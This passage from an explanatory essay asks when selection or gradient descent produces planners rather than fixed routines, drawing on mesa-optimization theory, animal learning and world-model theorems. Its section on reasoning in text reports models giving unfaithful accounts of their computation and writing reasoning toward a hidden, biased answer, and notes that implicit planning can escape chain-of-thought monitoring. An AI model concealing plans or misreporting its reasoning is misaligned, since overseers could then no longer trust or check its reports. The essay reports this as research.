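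Even then, picking a word in advance doesn't necessarily involve search. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate words active at once, but nobody has shown that it predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results. A model can also write "an" because "financial records" activates "accountant" and "accountant" activates "an", without considering another profession. These experiments show that some language models represent future words and adjust earlier words to suit them. The evidence that they compare alternatives is weaker than for the Sokoban network.

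### Planning inside the network and planning in text

Maar and colleagues call planning implicit if the plan exists only in the model's internal numbers, and explicit if the model writes it down. The rhyme planning is implicit. Many models also reason in writing before they answer. This *chain of thought* can clearly contain a search. Suppose a model writes down two routes to the airport, estimates how long each will take and recommends the faster one. It has compared the predicted results of alternative actions. The text stores the routes and their estimated times, even if no single pass through the network compares anything.

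Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues cite, argue that a model can't do principled reasoning on its own because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. This is some reason to doubt that a model can run a long search within one forward pass, though a short or rough search might fit. It is a weaker reason to doubt written reasoning, because a model that writes a thousand tokens gets a thousand passes and can read its earlier results.

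But a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the sum at about 92 while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

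A hidden plan can even shape a model's written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and others in which a prompt biased models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote out reasoning that justified this answer, and someone who read only the text would think the reasoning had led to it. Maar and colleagues interpret the wrong answer as an implicit plan, which the model holds from the start and writes towards, much as it writes towards a rhyme.

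For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen see implicit planning as a possible safety risk, since people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would miss it. They found little complex planning of this kind in models of up to 14 billion weights, but the ability grew with size, so such monitoring may miss more in larger models.

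## What decides between a fixed routine and a planner

Natural selection and gradient descent have each produced both fixed routines and planners, so knowing which process made a system doesn't tell us whether it plans. The table compares the main cases.

| System | Senses? | Remembers? | Predicts results of actions? | Compares alternatives? | Represents an objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No | No |
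| Thermostat | Yes | Only whether the heater is on | No | No | Arguably, in its dial |
| Predictive heating controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | For a few seconds | No | No | No |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Up to nine nests, for days | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Probably many separate values |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Unclear |
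| Image classifier | Yes | No | No | Only labels, not results of actions | No |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, partial routes | Depends on what "explicit" means |

Every system here that compares the results of actions has a memory. The wasp has a good memory too, but nobody has shown that she compares results. Only the predictive controller clearly represents an objective, because an engineer wrote it into the code. So the main question is why some systems search and others don't.

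### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the choice between a fixed routine and a planner depends on whether the work of choosing actions is easier to do in advance or at the time of acting. A base optimizer can tune a routine in advance, or it can build a system that does some of the choosing whenever it acts. They measure this work in bits, each of which halves the remaining options.

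Their model has four quantities:

- *P* is the number of bits the base optimizer applies in total, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *N* is the number of distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy.
- *x* is the number of bits of search that the product does in each situation it meets.
- *f*(*x*) is the number of bits the base optimizer must spend to build a product that can search that much.

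The base optimizer has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning, and must divide them among *N* situations. The product can use its whole search on the situation it is in. So:

bits per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the base optimizer will pick the *x* that maximizes this total while keeping *f*(*x*) no greater than *P*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*². Raising *x* slightly loses 20*x*/*N* bits of tuning for every bit of search gained, so more search increases the total until *x* reaches *N*/20. With 20 situations, the best *x* is 1 and the total is 50.5 bits, barely more than the 50 from a pure routine. With 200 situations, the best *x* is 10 and the total is 10 bits, twice the 5 from a pure routine.

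The formula 10*x*² assumes that a small amount of search takes few bits, which may be unrealistic. Hubinger and colleagues say that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. We can represent this by adding a fixed 500 bits to any design that searches, however little.

| Situations (*N*) | Pure routine | Best searcher, no start-up cost | Best searcher, 500-bit start-up cost |
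|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50.5 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 141 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |

With the start-up overhead, the best design does no searching until *N* reaches about 141. The best *x* then jumps from 0 to about 7.1, and all 1,000 bits go to the ability to search, with none left for tuning. A slightly more varied environment can therefore change the best design from a pure routine to one that depends entirely on search.

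More training doesn't change this threshold, because once *P* is large enough for the search, extra bits help both designs equally. If the model is right, the variety of training tasks matters more than the length of training.

A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. The discussion settled on Yudkowsky's measure, log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of all possible weight settings that would score at least as well as the trained ones. This makes *P* meaningful in principle, though nobody could easily calculate it for a large network.

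### Situations that share a policy

The model's weakest assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. A bacterium may meet food gradients in any direction, at any steepness and in countless bodies of water, but it does tolerably well in nearly all of them by tumbling less when conditions improve. The model predicts search if *N* counts all these situations, but *N* is close to 1 if it counts the policies the bacterium needs, and then a fixed routine is enough.

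Another commenter on the post made a similar point about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text, so adding tasks didn't leave less training for each one.

Suppose we change the model so that a tenth of all tuning helps in every situation, while the rest helps in only one. With 200 situations and no start-up overhead, a pure routine gets 104.5 bits per situation instead of 5. The best amount of search is about half a bit, which raises the total by only 0.24 bits. Even with a million situations, search would add only a quarter of a bit.

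This probably makes routines look too good, because shared rules can settle only some decisions. A rule against pushing boxes into corners helps on nearly every Sokoban level, but improving it won't determine which box to push first. Search is most useful for the decisions that remain, which are many on a Sokoban level and very few for a bacterium in a food gradient.

The model also assumes that building a search is equally hard in every environment. One commenter called this "blatantly false", because a useful search needs knowledge of its problem. Without that knowledge, the search would repeat work the base optimizer had already done. Hubinger replied that the difficulty does vary, but that he expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build a search.

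There was also disagreement about whether a search would work well once built. A search can handle new situations only if the system knows its options, what each would lead to, and how good each result would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches using the exact rules of the game. A learned search would have to use a learned model, which could be wrong. The same commenter noted that developers got strong play in the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft* without building in AlphaZero's kind of search, though the networks might have learned to do some searching without anyone detecting it.

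Hubinger thought AlphaZero without its search would play chess at about the level of an International Master, a title below grandmaster. If so, tuned heuristics can do very well even in a game known for rewarding search. But he suspected the network might already be doing some search internally, which would make its performance weaker evidence of what heuristics alone can do.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with plants and animals. They argue that natural selection has to spread its optimization over a huge range of situations, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, must be simple. Animals with nervous systems can have more complex policies because they do some of the optimization themselves. But a dandelion and a mouse in the same field face much the same weather and seasons, so the number of situations doesn't explain why only the mouse has a brain. The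 mouse can move quickly, so it has many more actions to choose from and gains more from choosing well.

### Short programs and fast ones

A bias towards simple solutions might also favour search. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed policy, because it replaces a long list of actions with a method for finding them. Suppose a maze has 10,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing every turn takes 10,000 bits. If a program that finds a path through any maze takes 2,000 bits, a base optimizer that has a strong bias towards short programs will select it, even if training includes only that one maze.

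The example shows that compression favours general methods, but a general method need not be a search. A rule to keep one hand on the wall is even shorter, and it gets a walker out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, without comparing routes. Compression favours search only when no simple rule works. Sometimes there is nothing to compress. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on random noise has to memorize its answers.

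The pressure to compress may be greater when the base optimizer has to work through an information bottleneck, such as a genome that specifies a brain.

A penalty on running time has the opposite effect. If thinking is slow or takes a lot of computation, the base optimizer does better to work out the answers beforehand and build them in as heuristics. In the model without a start-up cost, suppose each bit of search takes time worth half a bit. With 200 situations, the best *x* falls from 10 to 5 and the total falls from 10 bits to 6.25. If each bit of search took time worth 0.9 bits, search would improve on the pure routine by only 0.05 bits.

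Animals fit this part of the theory fairly well. Rats pause at a fork early in learning and stop pausing once a simple rule works. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey could plan without losing any time, but even they benefited from planning only in moderately cluttered places. A wasp that stood still to compare feeding schedules would lose hunting time, and feeding her young in order of age already works well.

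Training can push a network towards either heuristics or search. Developers often spend far more computation on training a model than on running it once, which favours heuristics. But if they let a language model write a long chain of thought, it can spend much more computation on a hard question, which makes search more practical.

### Memory and capacity

A system that searches has to keep track of what it has already tried. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that memory favours search because a system can save intermediate results and continue from them later. The Sokoban network does this when it carries a partial plan from one move to the next. A chain of thought gives a language model a similar advantage.

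But memory is neither sufficient for search nor strictly necessary. The wasp can remember her nests without planning, and a Sokoban network with no memory between moves showed signs of planning, though it needed enough computation before it had to act.

The range of algorithms that a system can run also matters. Hubinger and colleagues first called this "algorithmic range" and later switched to the more familiar term "model capacity". A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it is. One commenter objected that capacity and algorithmic range are different, because a large enough table has the capacity to store the best move for every chess position, but the only algorithm it can run is looking up the answer.

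More capacity can therefore make search either more or less likely. A tiny network can't hold a search algorithm. A somewhat larger one might have room for a search but not for all the separate answers, so it has to compress them. A vast one might have room for so many heuristics that it hardly needs a search. One participant thought that with enough capacity and training, a large bundle of heuristics could play chess well, while Hubinger thought performance would keep improving as the system did more optimization.

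Developers can also reduce the need for a learned search by building a search into the program. If that search is a strong tree search, training may only have to produce good scores for it to use.

### Can small steps get there?

Even if a planner would do best, a process that works by small improvements may never reach it. Suppose a base optimizer has 1,000 bits to divide between building a search and tuning responses to 200 situations, and the search doesn't work until it has 500 of them. A pure routine gets 5 bits per situation, and the best searcher gets 7.1. But when 250 bits have gone into an unfinished search, only 750 are left for tuning, and the system gets 3.75 bits per situation. That falls to about 2.5 when the search just begins to work, and doesn't get back to 5 until the system can do about 2.9 bits of search. A process that accepted only improvements would therefore keep the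 routine.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a much more gradual path. They compare a driver who memorizes instructions such as "sharp left at the gas station" with one who learns a street map and can work out new routes. The second driver adapts much faster, and they argue that this difference matters even when the shift from one method to the other happens in small steps. Their animal example is a beaver that might notice that rotten twigs break, expect similar twigs to break too, and fetch different ones. They admit that they are speculating about beavers and that some insects may do the same.

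The street map supports their view because even a partial map is useful. A driver who knows only the streets around a blocked road can find a way past it. The rats that stopped pressing a lever for devalued food also benefited from looking just one step ahead. But the driver and the rats already had a good memory, some way of telling better results from worse, and the ability to act on the difference. The examples show only that a little planning can help once those parts exist.

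The two views are compatible if most of the parts evolve for other reasons. An insect needs a memory for places to get home, and an animal with habits needs stored values. If such parts cover 450 of the 500 bits, search needs only 50 more to get started and becomes worthwhile at about 45 situations instead of 141. A lucky variation or a noisy training step is more likely to get past this lower barrier.

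The Sokoban network, which benefited from extra thinking time early in training, seems to have learned to plan easily. It extends routes one square at a time, and a slightly longer route can be useful straight away, so the reward could improve before gradient descent had built the whole search.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning to predict people could also give a system some of the parts of a planner. People often pursue goals, so a system that predicts them may need to reason about optimization, and it might reuse that ability to do its own optimizing. A commenter replied that a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesize, and that even a system that can reason about arithmetic might use different machinery to add two numbers. Predicting a plan is closer to making one than these comparisons suggest, because one way to predict a chess player's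 move is to look for a good move. But a predictor could also rely on heuristics about what players usually do.

### How learning can smooth the path

Learning during life can help selection find a design that it would otherwise miss. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) with a simulated organism whose neural network had 20 possible connections. Only one arrangement of the 20 gave the organism any benefit, so getting 19 right was no better than getting none right.

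Each connection had its own gene, which could take three forms. A 1 meant the connection was present, a 0 meant it was absent, and a question mark left a switch for the organism to set during its life. On every learning trial, the organism set all its switches at random. If it found the one good network, it kept those settings. Its offspring inherited the genes but not the settings.

Without learning, there are 2²⁰ possible networks, or about a million, and nothing indicates which ones are close to the good one. With learning, a partly correct set of genes becomes useful. Suppose an organism has ten correct genes and ten question marks, and gets 1,000 trials. Each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the organism has about a 62 percent chance of finding the good network. If one question mark changes to the correct fixed gene, the chance rises to about 86 percent, so selection can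 favor each step toward the good network.

With learning, the simulated population found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Evolution without learning never solved the problem, partly because mating breaks up a perfect set of genes, so an organism that had one by luck would leave, on average, fewer than one equally good descendant. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, describes a similar benefit, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, in that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

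The selection pressure to fix the last few genes was weak. An organism with three switches left to learn needs only about eight trials on average to set them correctly, so it gains little from having one of those connections fixed genetically. Learning can therefore lead selection towards a good design and then weaken the pressure to make that design innate.

The simulation doesn't show how planning evolved, because its organisms don't predict anything and learn only by random attempts. They also have to recognize the good network when they find it, an ability that Hinton and Nowlan say must exist before the Baldwin effect can work. The fitness landscape is deliberately extreme as well. If each improvement to a brain already helps a little, there is no sharp jump in fitness for learning to smooth, and Hinton and Nowlan accept that the effect would then be of little interest.

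Their result does refute the argument that selection can't build a complex mechanism if the incomplete versions are useless, because those versions aren't useless to an organism that can complete the mechanism by learning.

### When learning pays

Learning isn't always worth having. The biologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that it helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one, according to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994).

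Suppose a bird eats ten meals in its life and chooses red or blue berries for each one. Only one colour is nourishing. A bird with a fixed taste always eats the same colour. A bird that learns picks a colour at random for its first meal and switches if it wasn't nourishing.

| When the good colour changes | Good meals with a fixed taste | Good meals for a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 9.5 |
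| At random between generations | 5 | 9.5 |
| At random before every meal | 5 | 5 |

Learning which colour is good to eat helps a bird only if that colour changes sometimes, but not before every meal. If it never changes, selection can give the bird the right preference from birth and spare it a bad first meal. If it changes before every meal, the last meal doesn't help the bird choose the next one.

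The digger wasp fits this pattern. Paralysed prey was good food for her ancestors' larvae and still is for hers, so selection could fix the hunting and egg-laying. She has to learn where her burrows are because they are in different places from her mother's, and she can rely on what she learned because they don't move.

The same reasoning suggests that planning will do better than habit when the best action keeps changing but the rules that connect actions to results stay the same. Every Sokoban level needs different moves, but walls always block boxes. A rat's food may lose its value overnight while the lever still delivers it. A habit is enough if the same action keeps working throughout an animal's life. If the rules changed as often as the best action does, a world model would be out of date before the system could use it.

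These ideas are difficult to test on real animals. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. But to compare species, biologists have to make assumptions about the species' evolutionary past that are often impossible to verify, and theorists mean different things by "change".

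Biologists have had more success measuring the disadvantages of learning. In 2003 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that breeding fruit flies for better learning made their larvae worse competitors. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of work on fruit flies, reports that the better learners also had shorter lives. Conversely, breeding flies to age later, or to tolerate poor food as larvae, made them worse at learning. In one comparison, young flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40 percent less well, though this difference disappeared with age.

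These drawbacks help explain why flies don't learn as well as they could. Flies evolved better learning in a laboratory experiment, so ordinary flies haven't reached a biological limit. But better learning doesn't weaken every other trait. *No trade-off between learning ability and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster* found that breeding flies for learning didn't significantly change their resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside a host and kill it. Breeding for resistance didn't significantly change their learning either.

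The fly experiments also support a mixed view of the Baldwin effect. According to *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, one of them gave the first direct evidence that learning can speed up genetic evolution in some circumstances and slow it down in others. None of these experiments measured the fitness burden of planning, which could be quite different from that of learning to avoid a smell.

### A world model is not yet a search

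A system that has learned nothing about how its world works can't do some tasks well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The agent in the proof sees the whole state of its environment and receives a goal, such as reaching one place and then another. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states never change.

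A goal can allow either of two outcomes. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is good at achieving such goals, we can infer from its choice which of the two is more likely to succeed.

An outsider can estimate a probability from many such choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 percent of the time. The outsider asks the agent to press it 100 times and to aim for either at most 40 openings or more than 40. The agent has to commit to one target with its first action. A good agent will choose "more than 40". The outsider repeats the question with higher numbers, and the agent switches to "at most" at about 70, which gives an estimate of about 70 percent.

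The theorem limits the error of such estimates. Let *p* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then:

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.075 for goals of up to 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. But an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't contain any. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover even part of the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices.

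They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. An agent that randomizes must still learn about its world, though an outsider gets a less accurate estimate of that world from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that the agent doesn't need to be able to achieve as wide a range of goals as the original theorem assumed.

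Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Similarly, a book could list the best first turn for every car journey between any two towns. A reader could work out which roads are slow by comparing the entries, so the book contains information about the roads. But looking up a turn doesn't involve predicting anything or comparing routes.

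This is a looser sense of "world model" than an internal representation that makes predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

The theorem makes search more plausible when combined with limited capacity. A thousand towns allow about a million journeys, which might fit in a very long book. If drivers can ask for any route through five towns in order, there are about a million billion possible requests. No book could list them all, so a system that handles them well has to compute its answers from something smaller. A map and a way of searching it would be enough, but heuristics might be too, so this is a reason to expect search in very general agents but doesn't prove they use it.

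The theorem also doesn't show how often selection produces general agents. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have needed world models because a failed first attempt could kill them, which would make special explanations such as complex social lives unnecessary. This may be true of an animal that has to pursue many new goals at short notice. The theorem doesn't apply to a wasp, which pursues the same few goals all her life, or to the Sokoban network, which has a single goal, although that network learned part of a world model anyway.

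### When reward produces thinking

Why would training on reward ever produce thinking, if thinking takes time and brings no reward by itself? *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies this question with a model in which an agent can take thought actions as well as ordinary actions that can change the world or bring a reward. A thought action changes only the agent's internal state, which may lead it to act differently afterwards.

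Rewards are worth less the longer they take to arrive. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent. An agent starts with a poor routine worth 0.5, and one step of thinking would switch it to a better routine worth 0.8. Thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5, so training will favour thinking. Later the agent may learn to start the better routine without thinking. That is worth the full 0.8, so training will remove the thinking step.

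Hanna and Corrado proved that the best possible policy in their model never includes a thought action. Thinking is useful only while the agent's immediate responses are worse than what it could do after thinking. This resembles the shift from planning to habit in rats. Thinking might therefore persist in an agent that meets too many new situations to learn a good immediate response to each.

Whether thinking appears depends on what the agent can already do. If all its internal states lead to equally poor behaviour, it gains nothing by switching between them. Hanna and Corrado tested this on a five-by-five grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that went to the bottom right corner after the signal "A" and to the top left after "B". They then rewarded it only for visiting the bottom right and then the top left, a task it hadn't practised.

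The pretrained network learned fastest when it could produce the signals itself. It learned to produce "A", go to the first corner, produce "B", and go to the second. A pretrained network without the signals learned much more slowly, and networks without pretraining never learned the task. Pretraining made it possible for the network to learn to think, because it gave the network routines that its own signals could trigger.

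Hanna and Corrado also argue that language models are ready to benefit from thinking. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the correct partial sums written into the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 5 percent of the sums right without the partial sums and 96 percent with them. Because the model only had to do the last addition when it was given the partial sums, the experiment shows that models can use good intermediate results, but not whether they would have produced those results themselves.

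"Thinking" in this theory is also broader than planning. The signal "A" switches on a routine for reaching a corner, and the agent doesn't have to predict where the routine will take it or compare it with another. The Sokoban network does something closer to planning, but it searches within the calculation for each move rather than through separate thought actions. Hanna and Corrado suggest that future work could connect the two by making an agent's thought states correspond to states of the world, so that a sequence of thoughts could represent a possible sequence of actions.

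## Where natural selection and gradient descent differ

The arguments about varied situations, memory and small steps treat natural selection and gradient descent as the same kind of process. This is partly justified, because similar equations describe both. But some differences between them could affect whether selection can produce a planner and how likely one is to appear in training. Others matter mainly for the claims that a planner's goals will diverge from the criterion that selected it and that its abilities will suddenly improve.

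### How similar the equations are

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande derived an equation for how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation:

change in average traits = genetic covariance × gradient of log average fitness

The gradient is the rate at which the logarithm of average fitness rises as the average value of a trait increases. The genetic covariance describes how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together.

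Suppose leg length in a wolf population has a heritable variance of 4 cm², and an extra centimetre of average leg length would raise log average fitness by 0.05. The average leg then grows by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 cm in a generation. With a variance of 1 cm², it would grow by only 0.05 cm. If wolves with long legs tend to have wide paws, with a genetic covariance of 1 cm², the average paw also widens by 0.05 cm, even if paw width makes no difference to survival.

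Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result. Lande's equation uses the covariance instead of a step size, and it adds the result because selection raises fitness while training lowers an error. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, fits both processes into one formula:

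change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is usually the slope of performance, and the metric rescales it. In natural selection, the metric is the covariance of the traits. In Newton's method, a classic way to find a maximum or minimum, the metric comes from the curvature of the surface. Adam, a popular training method, estimates a metric from recent gradients and adds a bias called momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps.

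Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into two parts. One part comes from some types becoming more common, and the other from the types themselves changing. This split holds by definition, so the formula covers many processes but doesn't predict what any of them will do. Frank calls it a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

Grimmer objects that the formula only classifies algorithms. It can label the parts of a training method, but it doesn't tell a biologist what kind of reproduction or mortality would carry that method out, or whether any would. He also complains that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from evolution. His own approach divides a large asexual population into lineages and works out how much random drift each one must have:

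variance of drift = variance added by mutation − growth in the lineage's own variance

If mutation adds a variance of 0.010 in a generation and the lineage's variance grows by 0.004, the drift must have a variance of 0.006. With noise of this size, gradient descent on random batches of examples faithfully simulates asexual evolution. Adam does so only after a small change to its momentum.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Grimmer's proof is for asexual populations, but mice, crows and people reproduce sexually. Simple models also tend to hold the fitness of each design fixed, whereas in nature it often depends on what other organisms are doing. Among side-blotched lizards, for example, throat colours rise and fall in a repeating cycle, so the population never settles on a best one. (Networks that train by playing against each other can go in circles too.)

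The noise in the simplest models of natural selection also differs from the noise in training. Suppose two weights have no effect on the error on average, but any batch of examples that pushes one up also pushes the other up. Gradient descent will move them together, while random mutations will move them independently.

Even if the equations for natural selection and gradient descent matched perfectly, that would only show that the two processes take each step in the same way. They could still end up in different places, just as two hikers who always walk uphill will reach different summits if they start on different mountains. The similarity is a good reason to investigate whether small improvements lead to a planner in both processes, but it doesn't show that they do.

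Ideas from machine learning may also help explain evolution. Statisticians used to expect that a model with more adjustable numbers than its data required would memorize the data, including the errors. Very large networks often do better on new examples than medium-sized ones, apparently because training tends to reach simple, smooth solutions among the many that fit. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, predicts a similar pattern in the gene networks that control an organism's responses, in which yeast should generalize better to unfamiliar conditions than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast.

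This prediction has no new data to support it. If it is right, extra capacity doesn't simply fill up with memorized responses, which removes one reason to doubt that a huge network would learn to search. But a general solution can still be a fixed routine, such as a bacterium's rule for tumbling, which works in chemical gradients that neither the bacterium nor its ancestors ever encountered.

### Blind mutations and calculated steps

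Mutations don't tend to occur where they would be useful. Selection keeps the ones that happen to help, so a population has to produce many failures to find an improvement. Gradient descent instead calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the error.

The advantage of a calculated step over a random one grows with the number of weights. A calculated step points straight down the slope, while in a network with a million weights, a random step typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient, and half of such steps increase the error. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, says that evolution's average step also follows the gradient, given a few assumptions, and that calculating the gradient directly is just a vastly more efficient way to get the same update.

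Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need far less computation by avoiding evolution's waste, such as repeating mutations that have always been lethal, but couldn't say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

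A more efficient process can do more optimization in the same time, but in Hubinger and colleagues' model of the choice between tuning and search, extra optimization eventually helps routines and planners equally. Efficiency therefore makes a planner more likely only where the parts of a search have to improve together. Gradient descent can adjust all of them in one step, whereas selection can't improve them until suitable mutations arise.

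Natural selection also has an advantage: it can try different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a fixed design. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, mentions this in a footnote. Evolution can add a new brain region over many generations, but gradient descent can't add a memory to a network designed without one. Training is therefore less likely to produce a planner unless the designers happen to supply a suitable structure, as they did with the Sokoban network's board-shaped memory.

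Both processes can also preserve accidents. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the researcher Naomi Saphra argues that small events early in training can push a model in a direction it never recovers from. She compares some of the resulting structures to vestigial organs. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but classifiers do better if researchers prevent them from forming during training. So a trained network may contain a routine just because it was the first thing to work, even if a planner would have done better in the end.

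### The information funnel

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this with the more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons, in the neocortex alone (*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, 2021). With only one bit for about every 16,000 synapses, genes can't list the connections one by one and must specify rules by which a brain grows and learns.

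Byrnes later added the correction that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks people learn almost everything they know during their lives, even on very conservative assumptions.

Training has no comparable bottleneck. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is roughly a thousand times the size of the human genome, and gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most important difference that they know of. Natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the human genome in each generation, while a network can learn far more from each batch of text.

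This difference makes a planner less likely in training. A process that has to describe its product briefly benefits from specifying a general method, such as planning, while a process with plenty of room can store the answers instead. In what they called a wild guess, Yudkowsky and Soares described Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, as an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns with some deeper structures among them. They credited models of that generation with some ability to imagine and plan, perhaps comparable to a beaver's when it builds a dam. By August 2025, they already found newer models less shallow.

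A large network still has to compress its training data. If a model with 800 gigabytes of weights trains on 40 terabytes of text, it can store at most about a fiftieth of the text verbatim, and has to find patterns to retain more. A reader of Buckman's essay doubted that comparing weights with genomes is useful at all. In this reader's view, networks have so many weights because engineers connect everything to everything, which suits their hardware, and the model that matters is probably much smaller and sparser. The number of weights therefore indicates how much a network could memorize, which may be far more than it does.

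People have drawn opposite conclusions about goals from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but genes had no room for a complete guide to when pretending was safe, so it was simpler to build people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent, they argue, has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly talk without any friendliness behind it. They add that even most evolved animals didn't turn out like humans in this respect. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

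In the 2026 proposal to compare training with selective breeding, the lack of a genomic bottleneck in training is good news. A dog's genome has no room for a concept like "what people want from a companion", but a language model can learn that concept, and further training may tie its behaviour to it. The proposal includes the caveat that a model can understand what people want without being motivated by it. Both outcomes seem possible. Without the bottleneck, training can reach more kinds of solution, good and bad, but that doesn't tell us which kind it will reach.

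### Energy and time to think

Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that needs years to learn is vulnerable in the meantime. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In very dangerous places, animals may not live long enough to benefit from a better ability to learn. If planning brought an animal 5 percent more food but required a brain that needed 6 percent more, selection would remove the ability to plan.

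This penalty doesn't apply to a network of a given design. Byrnes gives the example of two computers running networks of the same design, one trained to predict words and the other to predict the pixels of images. Their processors carry out almost exactly the same operations, because the program runs the same way whatever the weights encode. A planner inside such a network takes no more time or electricity than a routine would, so training will favour it if it lowers the error at all. This makes a planner more likely than it would be in an animal.

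However, fixed computation also limits how long a network can think. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in sequence, so Yudkowsky and Soares count at most about 500 sequential steps per token. A 200-token chain of thought could in principle raise the total to 100,000. An animal can keep thinking for longer, though it may miss a meal or be eaten as a result.

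Byrnes sees another disadvantage for planners that emerge from training. Most of a network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. If a learned algorithm needs to sort a list or look something up in memory, it must imitate these operations by multiplication, which could be many times slower than ordinary code. He concludes that a team that designs such an algorithm by hand will have a large advantage over one that searches for it automatically.

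Byrnes's argument works best for complicated systems with many different parts. The search in the Sokoban network spreads routes from each square to its neighbours, a kind of calculation its layers do efficiently. His argument gives developers a reason to write elaborate planners themselves, but training can still produce simple ones.

### What corresponds to a lifetime of learning?

Evolution produced brains that keep learning, so it involves two processes, while ordinary training seems to involve only one. People disagree about whether gradient descent is more like evolution or more like the learning that brains do.

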